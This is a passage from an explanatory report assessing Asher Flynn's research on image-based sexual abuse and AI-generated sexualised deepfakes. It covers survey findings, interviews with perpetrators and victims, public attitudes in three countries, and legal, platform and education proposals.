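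But the government had committed to new offences months before the survey results came out in May 2017, so the survey did not start the reform. Speakman also pointed to two parliamentary inquiries, to principles the federal, state and territory governments had agreed on five days earlier, and to victims who had campaigned for change, including Noelle Martin. The researchers' earlier submissions probably did more to shape the bill, and the survey gave Speakman a strong statistic to use when presenting it.

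Monash also credits Flynn with helping to shape a "Crimes Amendment (Revenge Porn) Bill" in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT). The ACT legislation register lists the law that passed under a different title, *Crimes (Intimate Image Abuse) Amendment Bill 2017* (2017). Jeremy Hanson, an opposition member, presented it on 7 June 2017. He quoted RMIT's announcement of the one-in-five figure and then Henry, according to the official record of debates, ACT Hansard (2017). CityNews reported that the bill passed in August with the support of every party. Hanson cited the study again in that day's debate, also recorded in ACT Hansard, and a speaker traced the reform to a Senate inquiry and the national principles as well.

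The Greens' spokesperson for women also used the research in federal parliament. The speech, published as *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images)*, cited the survey's findings on disabled, Indigenous and lesbian, gay and bisexual people, and named Henry as chief investigator. These citations show that Australian politicians knew the research and found it useful. They credit a team, and usually Henry as its leader, so Flynn's own contribution is harder to identify.

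Monash's profile of Flynn is the only source for her influence on law in Britain and America, and it names no law in either country and no document that cites her. The group's survey results came too late to have influenced many of the laws there. England and Wales made sharing such images a crime in 2015, before the group had surveyed anyone. In the United States, 26 states had laws by September 2015 and 34 by early 2017, before the first results appeared.

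The project's British report may have reached the people who drafted some of the later laws, which include those on deepfakes. But McGlynn and Rackley had the most direct influence on record in Britain. They sent briefings to policymakers, and McGlynn and colleagues note that the MP Maria Miller was already using the idea of image-based sexual abuse in the House of Commons in July 2016.

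## What has she found about sexualised deepfakes, and what does she want done?

Flynn's first figures on faked sexual images came from the 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Of these, 14.1 per cent said someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered image showing them nude or in a sexual way. About 8 per cent admitted doing this to someone else, and men and younger people were more likely to admit it.

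The 14.1 per cent includes images edited by any means, not just AI deepfakes. It also covers anything since the person turned 16, which for most respondents included years before deepfakes existed. Software that let people without technical skills make deepfakes appeared only in 2018, and it still required a powerful computer and some time, according to an early Monash Lens article. Most of the fakes that people reported in 2019 were therefore probably made with older editing software.

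A newer survey led by Nicola Henry comes closer to measuring how common the abuse is. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), the survey covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. About one in 15 (7 per cent) said that, since they turned 18, someone had made, shared or threatened to release an intimate image of them that was created or altered with AI. In Australia the rate was 7.7 per cent. Almost 87 per cent of victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances.

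Henry's figure is half of Flynn's, but Henry asked a narrower question in a different set of countries, so the difference does not mean that the abuse has declined. Figures on perpetration need the same caution. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes a survey of over 7,000 people in the same three countries as Henry's. Of those surveyed, 3.2 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes.

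The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) reported that Google helped pay for Henry's study, and RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists Google's Trust & Safety Research team as a partner. Henry still used the results to argue that technology companies should do more to prevent the abuse.

### Are the victims mostly women?

In Henry's survey, 10.2 per cent of men and 3.8 per cent of women reported the abuse. These figures are hard to reconcile with part of Flynn's 2025 paper, which describes technology-facilitated sexual violence as gendered in both its nature and effects, and cites research in which women experience it at higher rates than men.

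Large surveys of image-based sexual abuse in general have tended to find little difference between men and women. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, surveyed over 16,000 adults in ten countries and found similar rates for both. Men now report more victimisation than women when the images are made with AI, and the same pattern seems to hold among teenagers. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18. Girls experienced more online sexual victimisation overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be targets when AI was involved.

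Extortion may explain part of the difference. Sextortion means threatening to share someone's intimate images unless they meet a demand, usually for money. The New Daily (2024) reported that in an earlier survey by Henry, 18.8 per cent of Australian men and 13.1 per cent of women said they had been victims of it. Flynn's interviews are consistent with this explanation. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* says that perpetrators targeted men for money, humour and humiliation, and often targeted women to harm, control or sexualise them.

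Women may also be less likely to find out that a fake of them exists. Henry warns that some people never do. The early Monash Lens article, by members of the team behind the 2016 survey, describes a three-month search in 2017 for sites that appeared to host non-consensual sexual images, real or fake. The team found 77 that anyone could visit, mostly showing images of women to heterosexual men, and none that specialised in images of heterosexual men. An extortionist has to contact the victim, but a stranger posting on such a site does not. If men more often face extortion and women more often have images posted this way, a survey of victims will miss more women. This is conjecture, but it would reconcile the surveys with what is visible online.

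The evidence better supports Flynn's account of who commits the abuse and the harm it causes. Men were more likely to admit the abuse in both surveys, and the women in Henry's study reported more fear for their safety and worse effects on their mental and physical health. The evidence so far does not support the claim that women are more often victims of AI-generated images.

### Interviews with perpetrators and victims

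Surveys give little insight into why people do this, so in June 2024 Flynn, Powell and a research assistant, Daniel Abdelahad, interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims across Australia. Eight of the perpetrators were men, and 11 of the victims were women. The interviews took place by audio call and lasted 48 minutes on average. Where possible, the team matched participants with interviewers of the same gender, because they had learned from earlier research that male perpetrators tell male interviewers more.

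All ten perpetrators had made and shared images, and one had also threatened to share them. They most often sent the images by direct message to the victim, to the victim's friends and family, or to their own friends. Seven had also committed image-based sexual abuse with real pictures.

Flynn and her co-authors identified four motives, one of which was money. Four victims described demands for payment from people they had met online. None of the perpetrators admitted to extortion, so the study's evidence for this motive comes only from victims.

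Only perpetrators named curiosity as a motive. They wanted to see what the technology could do, and several were surprised at how easy it was. This was particularly common among those aged 35 and over, some of whom said they had not grown up with such tools. But curiosity was rarely the only motive, and it cannot explain why all ten went on to share what they had made.

Both groups named causing harm as a motive, always after a breakup or a romantic rejection. One man said of his former partner that "he deserved this". A woman targeted by her former partner saw it as an extension of his earlier abuse and said "it was about control".

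Both groups also described encouragement or admiration from friends. Some men had made images of male friends as a joke, in one case about a friend whom the group teased for "acting a bit gay". Others enjoyed being praised for their skill. One said that sharing real pictures of women he had slept with was a "trophy", whereas his friends admired the fakes for their workmanship.

In Monash's announcement, Flynn said that such behaviour was normalised and encouraged "among some young men". That may be right, but the study provides little evidence about young men in particular, because the perpetrators she interviewed were aged 22 to 53, with an average age of almost 37.

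### How perpetrators excused themselves

Flynn and her co-authors use three theories to interpret these accounts. Male peer support theory, which the criminologist Walter DeKeseredy proposed in 1988, holds that some men abuse women partly because their friends encourage it and make it seem normal. The interviews extend the theory, since men gained status through technical skill as well as sexual conquest, and some of the targets were other men. Flynn and her co-authors argue that mocking a man as gay or weak still enforces ideas about how men should behave.

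The second theory, published by Gresham Sykes and David Matza in 1957, describes five "techniques of neutralization", or excuses that let people break a rule they broadly accept. A person can deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, deny that the victim deserves sympathy, attack those who disapprove, or appeal to a higher loyalty such as friendship. Flynn and her co-authors found all five, though perpetrators rarely attacked their critics. Some blamed AI for making the abuse so easy. Others called it a joke, and one called it "art". A man whose online group had altered and circulated a woman's pictures argued that she had put the originals online herself.

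Moral disengagement, the third theory, overlaps heavily with the second. It describes how people set aside their own moral standards to avoid guilt. Perpetrators used mild phrases such as "having fun", compared themselves with people who meant real harm, and spread the blame among their friends. Many accepted that deepfakes could be harmful but denied that their own were. Some victims also played down what had happened, often because nobody had physically hurt them. Flynn and her co-authors suggest that playing it down may have helped them cope.

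The interviews document these excuses well, but they cannot show what role the excuses played. Sykes and Matza thought that an excuse frees a person to act, so it has to come before the act, but one made up afterwards would sound the same in an interview. Flynn also took some of the categories she used to sort the transcripts from these theories, so finding examples of them is not a strong test of the theories.

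None of the perpetrators had faced a legal penalty. Three victims tried to report the abuse to police, who took no action. One said the police advised her to change her phone number, and another said they told her to delete the photo.

The sample was small and not representative. A recruitment company sent an unknown number of invitations to people in its database. Thirty-three people said they qualified, and 25 took part for a small payment. None identified as transgender or non-binary, and relatively few cases involved partners or former partners. Parliament was debating a new deepfake offence at the time, which may have made perpetrators more guarded. People willing to tell a researcher about abusing someone may also be those who think they did little wrong, which would make excuses look more common than they are.

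### Public attitudes in three countries

The same four researchers then examined whether the public also makes light of the abuse. Eaton led the study, and Flynn contributed to its design, funding and writing. In November 2024, the team surveyed 1,925 adults: 637 in the United States, 653 in the UK and 635 in Australia. They published the results in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025), which appeared online in December 2025 and in the journal's 2026 volume.

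Each participant saw one of six computer-generated images, each showing a non-existent woman or man who was Black, East Asian or white. Participants had to imagine that someone had made the image from a real person's social media photo and then shared it. They rated the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm to the victim, first for making the image and then for sharing it.

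| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's blame, making | 2.58 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| Victim's blame, sharing | 2.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Perpetrator's responsibility, making | 4.16 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| Perpetrator's responsibility, sharing | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.51 |
| Harm to victim, making | 3.96 | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| Harm to victim, sharing | 4.00 | 4.23 | 4.22 |

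The paper's text gives two of the British and Australian figures for responsibility the other way round, apparently through a slip in copying.

In all three countries, people mostly held the perpetrator responsible and saw the harm as serious. Americans were a little more inclined to blame victims. Eaton and colleagues suggest this may reflect American conservatism, recent setbacks for women's rights or the lack of a US law against making such images. They caution that they did not design the study to test the effects of conservatism or political change.

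Participants thought women were harmed slightly more than men when someone made an image of them (4.17 against 4.04) or shared it. Male participants saw less harm than female participants (3.98 against 4.23 for making). In the United States, participants thought making an image harmed a Black woman less (3.78) than an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). This pattern did not appear in the other two countries, or for sharing.

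Eaton and colleagues registered 12 predictions in advance, and four held, one of them only in part. The researchers also concluded that men did not blame victims more than women did. That result is doubtful, because they report averages for sharing of 2.61 for men and 2.34 for women, a gap that should be statistically significant in a sample this large. Either an average or the test is probably wrong.

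### New criminal offences

In 2022, Flynn published a chapter on deepfakes and criminal law, "Disrupting and preventing deepfake abuse", with the law professor Jonathan Clough and a third author, Cooke. In the 2025 paper, she and her co-authors argue that governments should consider making it a crime to create sexualised deepfakes, threaten people with them or possess them. They point out that existing laws about images someone has "taken" may leave out fakes, while laws about images "created" or "digitally altered" can include them.

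Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, concluded that such laws were inadequate to deter the abuse. They surveyed people in ten countries and found that those in countries with specific laws still reported committing and suffering it. But every crime continues to some extent after it is outlawed, so the useful comparison is with how much abuse there would be without the law. Flynn's interviews suggest the simpler problem that perpetrators had little reason to expect punishment. She and her co-authors also value criminal law as a public statement that the behaviour is wrong.

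Overreach is a more serious worry, especially for possession. In the survey that Hedrih describes, 18 per cent of people had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, most often out of curiosity, so a broad offence of possessing or seeking them out could criminalise many people. Every perpetrator interviewed had shared images, so the interviews provide no evidence about people who keep them to themselves. Flynn and her co-authors acknowledge this overlap, but reply that separate offences would remove ambiguity and recognise the harm. The case for criminalising creation is stronger. Participants in the attitudes study rated making an image almost as harmful as sharing it, although all of them had been told to imagine that someone had also shared it.

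Flynn and her co-authors describe Australia's 2024 federal legislation as criminalising the sharing of sexualised deepfakes without consent, which would not cover someone who makes an image and keeps it. But in a paper with Eaton as first author, the same four researchers count Australia among the countries that have criminalised creation.

The first prosecution leaves the question open because the defendant's images had circulated on X. The Queenslander's *‘I will heal’* (2026) reports that William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of creating or altering sexual material without consent and two of using a carriage service to harass or offend. He was 18 at the time of the offences. The prosecutor asked for "some actual custody" to deter others, while his lawyer stressed his youth, remorse and early plea. He avoided jail in October 2026.

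The case shows that police and prosecutors can now secure a conviction, which none of the victims Flynn interviewed had seen. But one prosecution in about two years is unlikely to change what most perpetrators expect.

### Tools, platforms and education

Flynn mainly argues that criminal law is not enough, because the tools for making sexualised deepfakes are so easy to find and use. In Monash Lens, she said that new AI tools, together with a general acceptance of deepfakes as harmless fun, give "access and motivation to a broader range of people". Her stated concern is access to these tools, and she has not called for limits on AI in general.

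She and her co-authors want governments to work together to regulate how deepfake tools are made available, searched for and advertised. Search engines could show warnings, and platforms could be required to remove apps that promote or facilitate the abuse. Because developers can operate from countries with weaker rules, Flynn and her co-authors call for international co-operation, but they do not explain how to secure it. Search engines and advertising platforms are probably easier to regulate than developers, since there are fewer of them and they have more to lose.

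A ban on tools could also cover software with lawful uses. Flynn and her co-authors reply that many countries already regulate deceitful and harmful expression, and that these precedents could serve as a framework. Rules against advertising a tool for sexual abuse are less likely to affect lawful software than rules about what software can do. In September 2025 the Australian government promised to restrict access to nudify apps and to make technology companies responsible for blocking them.

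Flynn and her co-authors also want developers and hosts to be held responsible for the harm their products enable, and pornography sites to screen for deepfakes. Screening would miss much of what the interviewees described, because they mostly shared images in private messages. It is also hard to tell from an image whether the person in it consented. These are good reasons to act before anyone makes the image.

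The eSafety Commissioner can already order platforms to remove sexualised deepfakes, with penalties for refusal, but by then the image is already circulating. Henry told The Queenslander that Australia's proposed digital duty of care could require online services "to prevent foreseeable harm" instead of responding afterwards. This is close to what Flynn wants, but the proposal was still before the Senate on 10 November 2026.

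Her last proposal is education. Many perpetrators already knew that deepfakes could hurt people, so telling them this is unlikely to achieve much. Flynn and her co-authors would instead address curiosity, the wish to show off and the approval of friends. They also criticise earlier campaigns about sexting for blaming victims. Eaton and colleagues recommend teaching men to empathise with victims and to step in when friends behave badly. The evidence they cite comes from programs on sexual violence more broadly, and they call for experiments to test whether training also reduces victim-blaming in image-based abuse.
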